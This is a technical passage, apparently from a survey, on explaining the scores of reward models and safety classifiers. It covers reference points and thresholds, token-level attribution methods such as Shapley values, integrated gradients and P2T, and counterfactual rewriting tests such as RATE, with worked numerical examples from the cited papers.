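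Subtracting 1,000 from the price leaves the credits at 650 and 450, because every step still adds the same amount. They now add up to the difference between g = 100 for the actual bids and g = −1,000 for no bids, which is not what the seller wanted to know. For the credits to sum to 100, the baseline must be an input for which g is zero, and having no bids no longer meets that condition.

Many other baselines do produce the reference value. With bids of 1,000 and 0 as the baseline, the higher bidder gets a credit of 100 and the lower bidder gets 0. With 0 and 1,000, they get 150 and −50. Both pairs of credits sum to 100, so the reference value alone doesn't determine the explanation. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over many admissible baselines, which reduces the bias but takes more computation. They also suggest clipping the function by replacing g with max(0, g), so that having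 no bids again has a value of zero. The Shapley values of the clipped price are 100 and 0, as the seller would expect. Clipping works only when the reference lies between the baseline's output and the output to explain, and it can introduce a smaller bias of its own.

The same problem can arise unnoticed in a reward model. If a blank response scores −4 and the actual response scores 2, a method that starts from the blank explains a gap of 6, even if the user had a different reference in mind. In *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark of explanation methods for tabular data, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry replaced removed features with zero, partly because this tends to give neural networks an output near zero. For a reward model, an output near zero would be no more neutral than any other.

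The reference can change what an explanation shows, as well as its total. Letzgus and colleagues explained a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. For a 96-year-old, nearly all facial features counted as evidence of age relative to a reference of 10 years, but relative to a reference of 80, mainly the area around the eyes did. In *XpertAI*, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) found that the mouth's contribution could change sign. For people whom a network judged to be over 77, the mouth counted as evidence of age in the ordinary explanation but as evidence against it in one restricted to outputs above 77. When the researchers covered the mouth with that of an average, younger face, the predicted age rose for many of the photographs, so the restricted explanation was more faithful.

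### Retraining and restructuring

Some attribution methods use no baseline input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's credit among the neurons that feed it. Subtracting the reference score ỹ changes only the constant in the last layer, which LRP does not attribute to any input, so the map stays essentially the same. Letzgus and colleagues propose two remedies.

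Retraining means training a new network to reproduce g for outputs near the reference. Its last constant stays frozen, since the network could otherwise make the shift by changing only that constant. This works for any architecture but can take a lot of compute, and the new network may reach the same outputs in a different way. If the original relied on a shortcut, the new network might not, and the explanation would then miss the fault.

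Restructuring rewrites the last layers without training. Suppose the output is Σ a_j w_j + b, where the a_j are the activations of the last hidden layer. The method finds a reference activation ã_j for each neuron such that Σ ã_j w_j = ỹ, and rewrites the function as

g = Σ (a_j − ã_j) w_j + b

Many choices of ã satisfy the condition. Letzgus and colleagues subtract a common amount t from all activations, set negative results to zero, and adjust t until the sum equals ỹ. The reference then contains the part of each activation above t, leaving at most t to explain, so large, coarse effects no longer obscure small ones.

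The auction price, for instance, can be written as half the sum of the bids plus half the difference between them. A small network can compute it with two activations, 2,000 for the sum and 200 for the difference. Each has a weight of one half, so they contribute 1,000 and 100 to the price. With a reference of 1,000, t is 100. That leaves 100 of each activation, so each contributes 50 to the 100 by which the price exceeds the reference. The difference between the bids, which had contributed a tenth as much as their sum, now contributes the same amount.

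The subtraction leaves each hidden neuron with an offset that LRP can't handle directly. If the neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, three ordinary ReLUs can replace each shifted neuron, and the rewritten network still computes g exactly.

Letzgus and colleagues tested both remedies on five small datasets with 4 to 13 input features, measuring error against Shapley values of the clipped function. On average, restructuring reduced the error by 22% and retraining by 17%, compared with rescaling the original map. These gains are modest, and considerable error remained. On a scale where random credits that add up to the right total get an error of 1, restructuring got between 0.12 and 0.61. The results also depend on one way of including the reference, and other admissible baselines would have given different targets.

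### Whether reward models have suitable last layers

Restructuring needs a single output, a linear last layer and a ReLU layer just before it. Reward models have the first two but usually lack the ReLU layer. In the default design in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the final hidden state goes straight into the linear head, so its entries can be negative and there are no ReLUs to split into three.

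A few reward models have larger heads. The head in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) has two linear layers, and vLLM's *qwen2 rm*, code for running reward models built on the Qwen2 language model, places a ReLU between two such layers. A head with this structure satisfies the assumption. *BaseReward* (2025), which compared designs for reward models that score text about images, got its best results from two layers with a SiLU between them, with 76.5% accuracy on one benchmark, against 71.2% for a single linear layer. SiLU is a smooth curve that dips slightly below zero, so the exact split into three ReLUs doesn't work there either.

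For most reward models, clipping the score to max(0, r − ỹ) is more practical. Shapley values and integrated gradients can explain the clipped score whatever the model's last layers look like, because they need only its outputs or gradients. With integrated gradients, the part of the path where the reward is below ỹ contributes nothing.

Choosing ỹ is harder here than in the auction, where 1,000 means the same for every item. A fixed reward of 1,000 or 0 means something different for each prompt, because c varies between prompts. Using the reward of another response to the same prompt as the reference avoids this problem, because that reward also shifts with c.

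### Thresholds for safety classifiers

The obvious reference for a safety classifier's score is its operating threshold, but many explanations measure from a logit of 0, which is a probability of 50%. If the software flags everything with a probability above 1%, the threshold in logits is log(0.01 / 0.99), or about −4.6.

Suppose a toy classifier starts from −5, adds 2 for "shoot" and subtracts 1 for "scene", and the software flags any message that scores above −4.6. A message with both words scores −4, a probability of 1.8%, so the software flags it. Compared with 0, the score is 4 points on the safe side, and a reviewer may wonder why the message was flagged. Compared with the threshold, it is 0.6 too high. Deleting "shoot" would lower the score to −6 and let the message through, while deleting "scene" would raise it to −3. Each word's contribution is the same with either reference, but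 only the threshold shows how far the score would have to move to change the outcome.

The threshold has to come from the deployed system. McKenzie and colleagues used a threshold for their probes that flags 1% of ordinary conversations. That threshold could fall at any score and does not mean a probability of 1%. Some systems have several thresholds. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the lower threshold is the right reference for explaining why a prompt was sent to the language model to be checked again, and the upper one for explaining why the probe alone classified a prompt as an attack.

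Letzgus and colleagues advise against explaining the yes-or-no decision directly, because many functions cross a threshold at the same place and differ everywhere else. In the auction, the price and its square divided by 1,000 cross 1,000 at the same point, but explaining them would assign different amounts to the bidders. Explaining the logit relative to the threshold keeps the model's own scale.

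A reward model that filters data also has a threshold, but a threshold set on one collection of prompts can keep a much larger or smaller share of the responses in another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds for six reward models that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a dataset. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses in the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of those in a related dataset.

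### Four references for a reward

Suppose a response has a reward of 2.0. The table shows how much there is to explain with each of four references, and what happens if we add 100 to every reward.

| Reference | Its reward | Gap | Gap after adding 100 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.0 | 102.0 | Why is the reward positive? |
| Average response to the prompt | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | What sets this response apart from typical ones? |
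| Rejected response | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Why did this response win? |
| Minimally edited response | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | What does this one change do? |

Zero is the default in much software, but it is the hardest of the four to justify. Developers can give it a meaning by adding a penalty on (r_A + r_B)² for each training pair, as *Helping or Herding?* proposes. Zero then lies roughly midway between the scores of the two training responses to each prompt. In TRL, Hugging Face's popular library for training reward models, this penalty is off by default (*TRL documentation*). One reason to leave it off is that accuracy fell in *BaseReward* as the weight of the penalty rose. *Direct Preference Optimization* has a more principled zero. It uses the chatbot itself to define a reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is zero when training has left the probability of a response unchanged.

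Comparing a score with the average for a set of reference responses removes c, but the result depends on who wrote the references. The amount of helpfulness that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's filter lost varied with the language model that generated them. Their references were also two to three times as long as the responses being scored, so an explanation relative to that average could largely reflect the difference in length. An average reward also doesn't correspond to any one text, so crediting individual words would require comparing the response with each reference separately and averaging the results.

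The rejected response is the comparison closest to a reward model's training, since the model learned to choose between two responses. Jiang and colleagues use this comparison by editing one response of a pair and checking whether the preference flips. In their example about advice for a school exam, making the preferred answer vague lowered its reward but left it ahead, while making it encourage cheating put it behind. But whether an edit flips the preference also depends on the other response. If that response is very poor, even a damaging edit might not flip the preference, and a user could wrongly conclude that the edit has no effect on the reward. Anything the two responses have in common also tends to cancel out. If both contain the same factual error, the explanation may leave it out, even if the error lowers each score by several points.

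Comparing a response with a minimally edited version of it cancels c and most other influences on the reward, leaving mainly the effect of the edit. However, few edits change only one thing. Deleting a disclaimer also shortens the response, and a reward model that favours long answers would lower the score for that reason alone. Replacing the disclaimer with a neutral sentence of the same length would separate the two effects.

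## Dividing a score among the words of a text

Suppose a user asks whether the tap water in Oslo is safe to drink, and a reward model gives these scores to four answers:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "safe" | 1.0 |
| "not safe" | −2.0 |

Added alone to the empty answer, "not" changes the reward by −0.2 and "safe" changes it by +1.0, for a total of +0.8. The full answer scores 2.8 lower than these separate changes would give together, because the two words combined make a false claim that neither makes alone. This −2.8 is an interaction, an effect of the pair rather than of either word, and attribution methods differ mostly in how they divide it between the words.

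All the methods in this section can work with a single output, so they suit both reward models and safety classifiers. Training on preference pairs does not determine how much credit a prompt word should get in a single reward, so the examples below hold the prompt fixed and give credit only to the words of the response.

### Removing one word

The simplest method deletes a word, scores the text again and takes the difference:

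credit_i = r(text) − r(text without word i)

Deleting "not" raises the reward from −2.0 to 1.0, so the word's credit is −3.0. Deleting "safe" raises the reward to −0.2, for a credit of −1.8. The credits add up to −4.8 instead of −2.0 because each includes the whole interaction between the two words. Each credit correctly gives the effect of deleting that word alone, but the credits aren't shares of the score.

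Removing words one at a time can also give them too little credit. Suppose a message contains two alarming words, and either one is enough to push a safety classifier's score to 0.98. Deleting either one alone leaves the score about the same, so both words get a credit of about zero.

Removing each word in turn from a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, including one on the full text. That is manageable for one response but takes a lot of compute for every response in a training run. The result also depends on what replaces the word. Deletion can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so many implementations substitute a fixed baseline token, which also keeps the length constant.

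### Gradients

A token's embedding is its vector before the first layer. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient of the reward with respect to every embedding at once. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of a word's embedding e_i by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the products:

credit_i = e_i · ∇_(e_i) r

This estimates how far the reward would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the reward keeps changing at its current rate.

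To apply this to the example, we need rewards for words that are only partly present. Let a (for "not") and b (for "safe") run from 0 when the word is absent to 1 when it is present, and suppose that

r(a, b) = −0.2a + b − 2.8ab

This formula reproduces all four scores. At a = b = 1 the slopes are −3.0 and −1.8, so gradient times input agrees exactly with removal. Replacing the last term with −2.8ab³ leaves the four scores unchanged but changes the slope for "safe" to −7.4, although removing the word would still change the reward by only 1.8.

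Integrated gradients relies less on a single point. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x₀ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, writes the credit of input entry i as

A_i = (x_i − x₀,i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) / ∂x_i dα

where f is the score to explain. A word's credit is the sum over the entries of its embedding. For smooth functions, all the credits add up to f(x) − f(x₀), a property known as completeness.

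In the first version of the example, integrated gradients gives −1.6 to "not" and −0.4 to "safe", splitting their interaction equally. In the version with b³, it gives −0.9 to "not" and −1.1 to "safe". Both pairs add up to −2.0, but "not" lowers the score more in the first and "safe" lowers it more in the second. The two versions give the same score to every real text and differ only on the path between real texts, which passes through blends of embeddings that correspond to no word.

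Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, typically between twenty and a few hundred, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Users can check the sum by comparing the total credit with the change in score, f(x) − f(x₀). Nguyen did this for a mixture-of-experts model, a language model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The median gap between the two was 56% of the change in score with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Most of the gap came from the model switching sub-networks along the path, which causes jumps in the output that the gradients don't capture. When Nguyen froze the choice of sub-networks, the gap with 200 steps fell to 17%. A reward model built on such a language model would probably have the same problem.

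### Shapley and Owen values

A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the reward over all the orders in which the words can be added, as with the bids in the auction. Adding "not" first changes the reward by −0.2 and adding it second changes it by −3.0, for an average of −1.6. Adding "safe" first changes the reward by +1.0 and adding it second changes it by −1.8, for an average of −0.4. These credits add up to −2.0. Unlike the credits from integrated gradients, they depend only on the four scores in the table.

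The method requires a reward for every subset of the words. Two words have four subsets, but twenty have about a million. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Shapley values to turn one reward into feedback for each part of a response during a chatbot's training, and it reduced the number of rewards needed in two ways. It divided longer responses into phrases or sentences instead of tokens, and it computed Owen values instead of Shapley values. The Owen calculation puts the units in nested groups and includes only orders that keep each group together, which reduces the number of rewards from about 2ⁿ to about n² for n units.

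Owen values don't always equal Shapley values, although *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that they do. The paper's own example shows the difference. It lists invented rewards for all eight subsets of the words in "I like apples", with 2.1 for the complete sentence. The Shapley values are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. If "like apples" forms a group, the Owen values are 0.35, 0.60 and 1.15. The difference is small here, but it grows with the interactions between words in different groups, so the explanation depends partly on how the words are grouped.

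Cao and colleagues replace absent units with blanks, and they acknowledge that the method assumes the reward model can score such incomplete texts meaningfully. They also define the value of an empty response as zero, whatever reward the model would give it. This definition adds an equal share of the blank response's real reward to every unit's credit. If a blank response scores −4 and the response has eight phrases, each phrase loses half a point. The blank response's reward includes the prompt's arbitrary offset, so the definition puts a share of that offset back into each phrase's credit.

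### Differences between successive prefixes

Applying the scalar head at every token gives a running score. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, credit each token with the change in this score:

credit_t = r(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y_≤t−1)

Here x is the prompt and y_≤t is the response up to token t. When we sum the credits, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the final reward minus the score of the prompt alone. One run of the model is enough to compute the credits for the whole text.

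The credits are −0.2 for "not" and −1.8 for "safe". They show where the running score changed, not which word was responsible. The later word receives the whole interaction between the two, so "safe" gets most of the penalty even though "not" made the answer false. If the answer were worded "safe it is not", the interaction would be credited to "not".

Standard training doesn't constrain the running score before the end of the text, so it needn't be a forecast of the final reward. If it were, each credit would usefully show how much a word changed that forecast. Li and colleagues treat the running score as an evaluation of the text so far, but the model may never have learned to judge unfinished answers. In the example, −0.2 is the model's score for an answer that stops after "not".

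### Attention weights

An older and cheaper idea uses numbers that the model computes anyway. Each attention part combines information from different tokens as a weighted average, with positive weights that add up to one. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the weights that the final token gives to the response tokens in the last layer, rescaled them to add up to one, and multiplied them by the reward:

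credit_i = α_i · r

The four scores don't determine the weights, but if the weights are 0.3 for "not" and 0.7 for "safe", the credits are −0.6 and −1.4. Because no weight is negative, every word in a response gets credit of the same sign, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The credits also depend on the arbitrary zero of the reward scale. Adding 100 to every reward would change them to 29.4 and 68.6, but wouldn't change the credits from removal, gradients, prefixes or ordinary Shapley values.

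The last layer may not reliably show which words mattered, because earlier layers have already moved information between tokens. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a film review calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". The attention method gave much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the important words. Cao and colleagues' own method gave +4.0 to "moving", +2.2 to "powerful", and negative credit to the complaint.

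The table collects the results for "not safe", using the first version of the smooth reward for the two gradient methods.

| Method | "not" | "safe" | Sum | Runs for n words | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −3.0 | −1.8 | −4.8 | n + 1 | What if this word alone were missing? |
| Gradient times input | −3.0 | −1.8 | −4.8 | 1, plus a backward pass | How sensitive is the reward to this word's embedding? |
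| Integrated gradients | −1.6 | −0.4 | −2.0 | One per step, each with a backward pass | How does the reward build up as all the words fade in together? |
| Shapley values | −1.6 | −0.4 | −2.0 | 2ⁿ, or about n² for Owen values | What does the word add on average, over all orders? |
| Prefix differences | −0.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | 1 | Where in the text did the running score change? |
| Attention (assumed weights) | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.0 | 1 | Which tokens did the last layer draw on? |

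### P2T and the choice of a null token

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces P2T, a method that combines the idea of removal with the speed of a gradient. P2T starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a worked solution instead of only the whole response. A step can contain hundreds of tokens, and P2T estimates how much each one influenced the step's score.

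They define the influence of token i as the change in the score R when a null token, one that carries as little meaning as possible, takes its place:

I_i = R(E) − R(E with e_∅ in place of e_i)

E stands for all the embeddings and e_∅ for the embedding of the null token. The text keeps its length. Computing this exactly would take a run for every token, so P2T uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which extends the reward's current slope in a straight line:

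I_i ≈ ∇_(e_i) R(E) · (e_i − e_∅)

One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all the tokens in a step. If e_∅ is a vector of zeros, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

The next stage turns the influences into training rewards. Each token in step s receives the step's score R_s plus a bonus in proportion to the size of its influence:

R_i = R_s + η · w_i · R_s, with w_i = |I_i| / Σ_j |I_j|

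The sum runs over the tokens in the step, and η is 0.5 by default. The most influential tokens get the largest rewards in a good step, which has a positive score, and the largest penalties in a bad one. The training algorithm adds these token rewards to its usual signal, which depends on whether the final answer is right.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, solved 13.2% of the problems in AIME24, a set of competition questions. Training on final answers alone raised the figure to 28.8%, and adding P2T raised it to 40.3%. The average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 53.8%. P2T also improved the score for every other combination of model and benchmark in Wu and colleagues' comparison, 40 in all.

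P2T had a second advantage in these comparisons because the other runs had no process reward model. When Wu and colleagues gave every token its step's score without dividing it further, the average was 50.6%. The step scores therefore contributed 2.6 points of the total 5.8-point gain, and dividing them among tokens contributed the other 3.2.

The choice of null token mattered about as much as the division itself:

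| Null token | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Mean of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4% |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| No division among tokens | 50.6% |

The padding token fills unused space in a batch of texts and almost never occurs inside a solution, so it tells the reward model little about the quality of the step. The end-of-turn token marks a complete response, and completeness is something a reward model may well judge. Replacing a word with it adds evidence as well as removing some, and the resulting rewards did no better than undivided ones. Vectors of zeros and averages carry no such meaning, but the model never saw them in training either. (A padding token inside a sentence is also unusual, though at least its embedding is a real one.)

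### Why the signed version did worse

P2T's standard formula ignores the sign of a token's influence. Suppose a good step scores 1 and has two tokens, with influences of +2 and −1. Their weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so they receive rewards of 1.33 and 1.17. The second token lowered the score, but it gets more reward than a token with no influence would.

Wu and colleagues also tried a signed version that gives a bonus to tokens that raise the score and a penalty to tokens that lower it. The average over the seven benchmarks fell from 53.8% to 52.6%, although the signed version would give the two tokens 1.33 and 0.83, which looks like a more sensible division.

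Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms are out of balance within a step. In the standard version, the bonuses in a step always add up to η · R_s. In the signed version, they can add up to anything between −η|R_s| and +η|R_s|, so two steps with the same score can receive different total rewards for reasons unrelated to their quality. Errors in the estimates may also do more damage in the signed version, which punishes a helpful token when its influence has the wrong sign. Such an error doesn't affect the standard version. They leave a better use of the signs to future work.

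### Better training is weak evidence for the credits

The signed credits are more informative about what drives the reward model, since they at least distinguish words that raised the score from words that lowered it. But the unsigned credits trained the better model, so a division of the reward can be useful for training without being a faithful explanation.

One reason is that reinforcement learning gets easier when feedback arrives throughout a response instead of only at the end. Chan and colleagues compared their attention method with an even division, which contains no information about which words matter. On a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 5.78 with feedback only at the end, 6.44 with the even division and 6.55 with attention weights, so the even division alone produced most of the gain. On film reviews, the even division did worse than feedback only at the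 end (6.60 against 7.21), and attention weights did better than both (8.32).

The effect isn't stable across studies either. Cao and colleagues used nearly the same dialogue task and the same reward model, but measured rewards on held-out prompts after training. The average reward was 6.17 with the even division, 6.93 with feedback at the end, and 7.31 with their Shapley-based method. Their clearest gain was on summaries of Reddit posts, where the reward rose from 1.60 to 4.35 and a language model judge preferred the new summaries in 61.2% of comparisons.

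Li and colleagues deliberately added random noise to the prefix credit of each token. The noise had the same spread as the credits in that response, and they adjusted the last token's credit to keep the total unchanged. Training with these noisy credits still beat training with feedback only at the end of the response. They present this as a strength of their method, and it is one for training. But it also means that a training gain doesn't show that the credits are accurate, because quite inaccurate credits can produce one too.

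Converting credits into training rewards can reverse their order. Koo and colleagues pass Shapley values through a softmax, which turns them into positive shares, and multiply the shares by the total reward. For "not safe", which has a total reward of −2, the Shapley values −1.6 and −0.4 become shares of 0.23 and 0.77, and the training rewards are −0.46 and −1.54. "Not" has the more negative Shapley value, but "safe" gets most of the penalty. The order reverses whenever the total reward is negative.

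Shapley values gave mixed results. On a dialogue dataset, they left the average reward almost unchanged, at 5.91 against 5.94, but raised the share of comparisons won against the untrained chatbot from 48.7% to 53.95%. On a second dataset, that share fell from 57.6% to 53.8%. The researchers also tried LIME, which scores many versions of a text with different words masked. It then fits a linear model to the scores and uses the model's coefficients as the words' credits. A weighted mix of LIME, Shapley values and the undivided reward, with weights from an automatic search, gave the highest average reward on both datasets.

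Chan and colleagues and Koo and colleagues also prove that their credits don't change which chatbot is optimal. The argument works for any division of the reward, including an even or a random one, so it doesn't show that the credits are accurate. Some methods assign rewards to tokens without explaining a reward model. For instance, *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in the chatbot's own predictions, and it too reports better training.

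### Direct tests

A direct test changes the words and scores the text again. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a paper on detecting dementia from text, gives the usual two tests for a classifier that outputs one probability, P. The deletion test masks the words with the highest credit and computes P_original − P_masked. The insertion test starts from the masked text, restores those words and computes P_restored − P_masked. Both differences should be positive if the words supported the verdict. For a reward model, we can use rewards in place of probabilities. Since almost any damage to a response may lower its score, we can also compare the result with that of masking the same number of random words.

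Nguyen ran both tests on language models that predict the next token. On the mixture-of-experts model whose credits failed to add up to the right total, integrated gradients ranked words better than random orders did for 91% of the predictions under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the error in the total correlated only weakly with the test results (−0.26 and −0.22), so whether the credits add up correctly is a poor guide to the quality of the ranking.

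Small credits are less reliable than large ones. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the actual effects of changing tokens in two language models, and found a lower correlation when it included every token. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that most tokens have such low credits that noise dominates. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that small amounts of noise can also change the ranking of words when a method spreads credit over many of them.

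Direct tests of word credits seem to be rare for reward models. Li and colleagues asked 20 people to judge whether the credits in ten responses each looked reasonable, and 97% of the judgements were positive, which shows only that the credits are plausible. Wu and colleagues compare null tokens by the training they produce, but they don't compare P2T's estimates with the effects of actually replacing tokens. That comparison would need one extra run per token on a sample of solutions. It would be useful because a straight-line estimate can be far off, as with the −7.4 and −1.8 for "safe" above.

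The closest test works on behaviours instead of words. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a description of a behaviour that a reward model seems to reward, adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response of a pair, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and scores both again. The description passes most convincingly if the first response's score rises and the second's falls.

A word-level test has to measure what the credits measure. Nguyen's general rule is that a test should change only the inputs that can receive credit and should measure the same score that the method explained. In the "not safe" example, deleting the word with the most negative credit should raise the reward the most. Under removal and Shapley values, that word is "not", and deleting it raises the reward by 3.0. Under prefix differences, it is "safe", and deleting it raises the reward by only 1.8. Prefix differences fail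 this test, but they would pass one that cuts the answer off after each word, because their credits are defined as the changes in score from one cut to the next.

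## Rewriting responses to see what moves the reward

Some properties that affect a reward, such as vagueness or flattery, can run through a whole response rather than belong to particular words, so dividing the reward among tokens won't reveal them. Researchers can instead have a language model rewrite the response to be less vague, score the new version, and take the difference in reward as evidence of how vagueness affects the score. This method needs only the reward model's scores. Because both versions answer the same prompt, the prompt's arbitrary offset cancels.

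The rewriting is the weak point because a language model that removes the flattery from an answer may also shorten it and correct its grammar.

### Edits that flip a preference

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues applied this approach to pairs of responses. They listed 15 attributes, including harmlessness, correctness, clarity, neutrality and verbosity, and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, edit each response once per attribute. GPT-4o first picked out the words that bear on the attribute, then rewrote the response around those words, making the preferred response worse on that attribute or the rejected response better.

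An edit to a response is a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. Worsening the preferred response gives a semifactual if its score stays above 0.5, say at 0.9, and a counterfactual if its score falls below that, say to 0.3.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small reward models, with 150 comparisons from each of three datasets: HelpSteer2 and the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences. The table shows how often at least one edit flipped the preference. The baseline is the better of two methods that don't use attributes. One is Polyjuice, an older text-editing model that wasn't run on HelpSteer2, and the other is prompting GPT-4o to make random changes.

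| Dataset | Method | Flip by editing the preferred response | Flip by editing the rejected response | Flips for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Attributes | 76% | 85% | 69% |
| | Best baseline | 74% | 40% | 26% |
| Helpfulness | Attributes | 81% | 98% | 80% |
| | Best baseline | 97% | 23% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 | Attributes | 83% | 39% | 33% |
| | Best baseline | 86% | 5% | 4% |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the rejected responses. Random changes are about as effective at making a preferred response worse, but they rarely improve a rejected one, and the baselines weren't instructed to improve anything. The coverage figures therefore show that GPT-4o can make a response better or worse on request, but not that the named attribute caused the flip.

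The prompt for the second step adds to this doubt because it shows GPT-4o both rewards and asks for a response that is worse on the attribute and also a worse answer overall than the other response. An edit for "clarity" may then flip the preference by introducing an error. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reuses the prompt and adds an instruction to change only the attribute, but keeps the requirement for a better answer overall. A prompt in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) drops that requirement and tells the language model to check that all other attributes are unchanged.

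Flips also depend on how heavily the language model edits, and with heavy enough editing, almost every attribute looks decisive. When Jiang and colleagues removed the instruction to work around the selected words, the edits changed more of the text. On the helpfulness data, the share of comparisons with flips for both responses stayed at 80%, but the share in which both responses also had an edit that did not flip the preference fell from 74% to 13%.

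### A check against known training data

To compare reward models, Jiang and colleagues computed a preference flip rate for each attribute, the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the model's preference. Only one of their three models, a version of DeBERTa called v2, had been trained on the harmlessness dataset, so a valid method should show that it behaves differently from the other two on that dataset.

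The check succeeded only when the edits worsened the preferred responses. In that case, the v2 model was most sensitive to harmlessness, avoiding an answer, neutrality and the handling of personal information. Its ranking of the 15 attributes had little in common with those of the other two models (rank correlations of 0.16 and 0.10, where 1 means the same order), while those two largely agreed with each other (0.68). When the edits improved the rejected responses, v2 no longer stood out. Its correlations with the other two were 0.54 and 0.73, and their correlation with each other was 0.62.

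Many preferred responses in the harmlessness data are just a question such as "What do you mean?", and GPT-4o often made them less appropriate by inserting "the hell". In 110 such pairs collected by Jiang and colleagues, the three small reward models scored the rude version higher 75%, 51% and 56% of the time, and two stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so 30% and 15% of the time. This is the most convincing result because the two versions differ by little more than two words, which leaves few other explanations for the scores. The edits also revealed less expected failures. In a comparison about betting on dog fights, adding details on how to spot a winning dog raised the reward of the rejected response, in one case above that of the refusal.

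A flip rate ignores the size of each change in reward. It also doesn't distinguish an edit that was meant to harm a response but raised its reward from one that lowered the reward too little to flip the preference. Size seems to matter for learning from such examples. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) studied a reward function learned for a simulated rescuer in a burning building on a grid. They paired parts of the rescuer's path with alternatives that start from the same position, and trained a neural network on the pairs as a stand-in for a human reader. Of six criteria for choosing the alternatives, a large difference in reward was the most strongly associated with how much the network learned. The network's predictions for new paths still correlated with the true rewards at no more than 0.60. The study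 used one grid world and no human readers, and people may benefit less. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) found in a user study that explaining an agent's behaviour by contrasting it with a familiar one worked no better than describing the behaviour completely.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average effect of an attribute on the reward instead of counting flips. This effect is the average amount the reward would change if a response gained the attribute and otherwise stayed the same.

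The simplest estimate subtracts the average reward of responses without the attribute from the average reward of those with it. This estimate is wrong when the attribute is correlated with something else that affects the reward. If the gloomy responses in a dataset also have more typos, gloom will appear to lower the reward even if only the typos do.

Comparing each response with its own rewrite removes this problem but introduces another, because the rewrite differs from the original in ways that nobody requested. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever attribute it is changing. Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite back again, and to compare the two rewritten versions with each other. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of response y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it. For a response that has the attribute, the single-rewrite and double-rewrite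 estimates are

single = r(x, y) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

double = r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

For a response that lacks the attribute, the double-rewrite estimate is

double = r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

RATE averages the double-rewrite estimates over all responses. The average can differ between responses that originally had the attribute and those that lacked it, so it makes sense to report the two averages separately.

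In one test, Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should make no difference to a reward model, but typos should. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and then rewrote that version to begin with "It" again:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
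|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would mean the reward model penalises an opening vowel. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words, the simple comparison and the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE stayed close to zero.

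They also tried a classifier that outputs the probability that a review is positive. Length should hardly affect this score, but they sampled the reviews so that the share of long ones among the positive reviews rose in steps from 50% to 100%. As this share rose, so did the simple comparison's estimate of how much length raises the score. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate didn't drift. Simple safety classifiers have the same kind of output, so RATE should also work on them.

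### When the errors cancel

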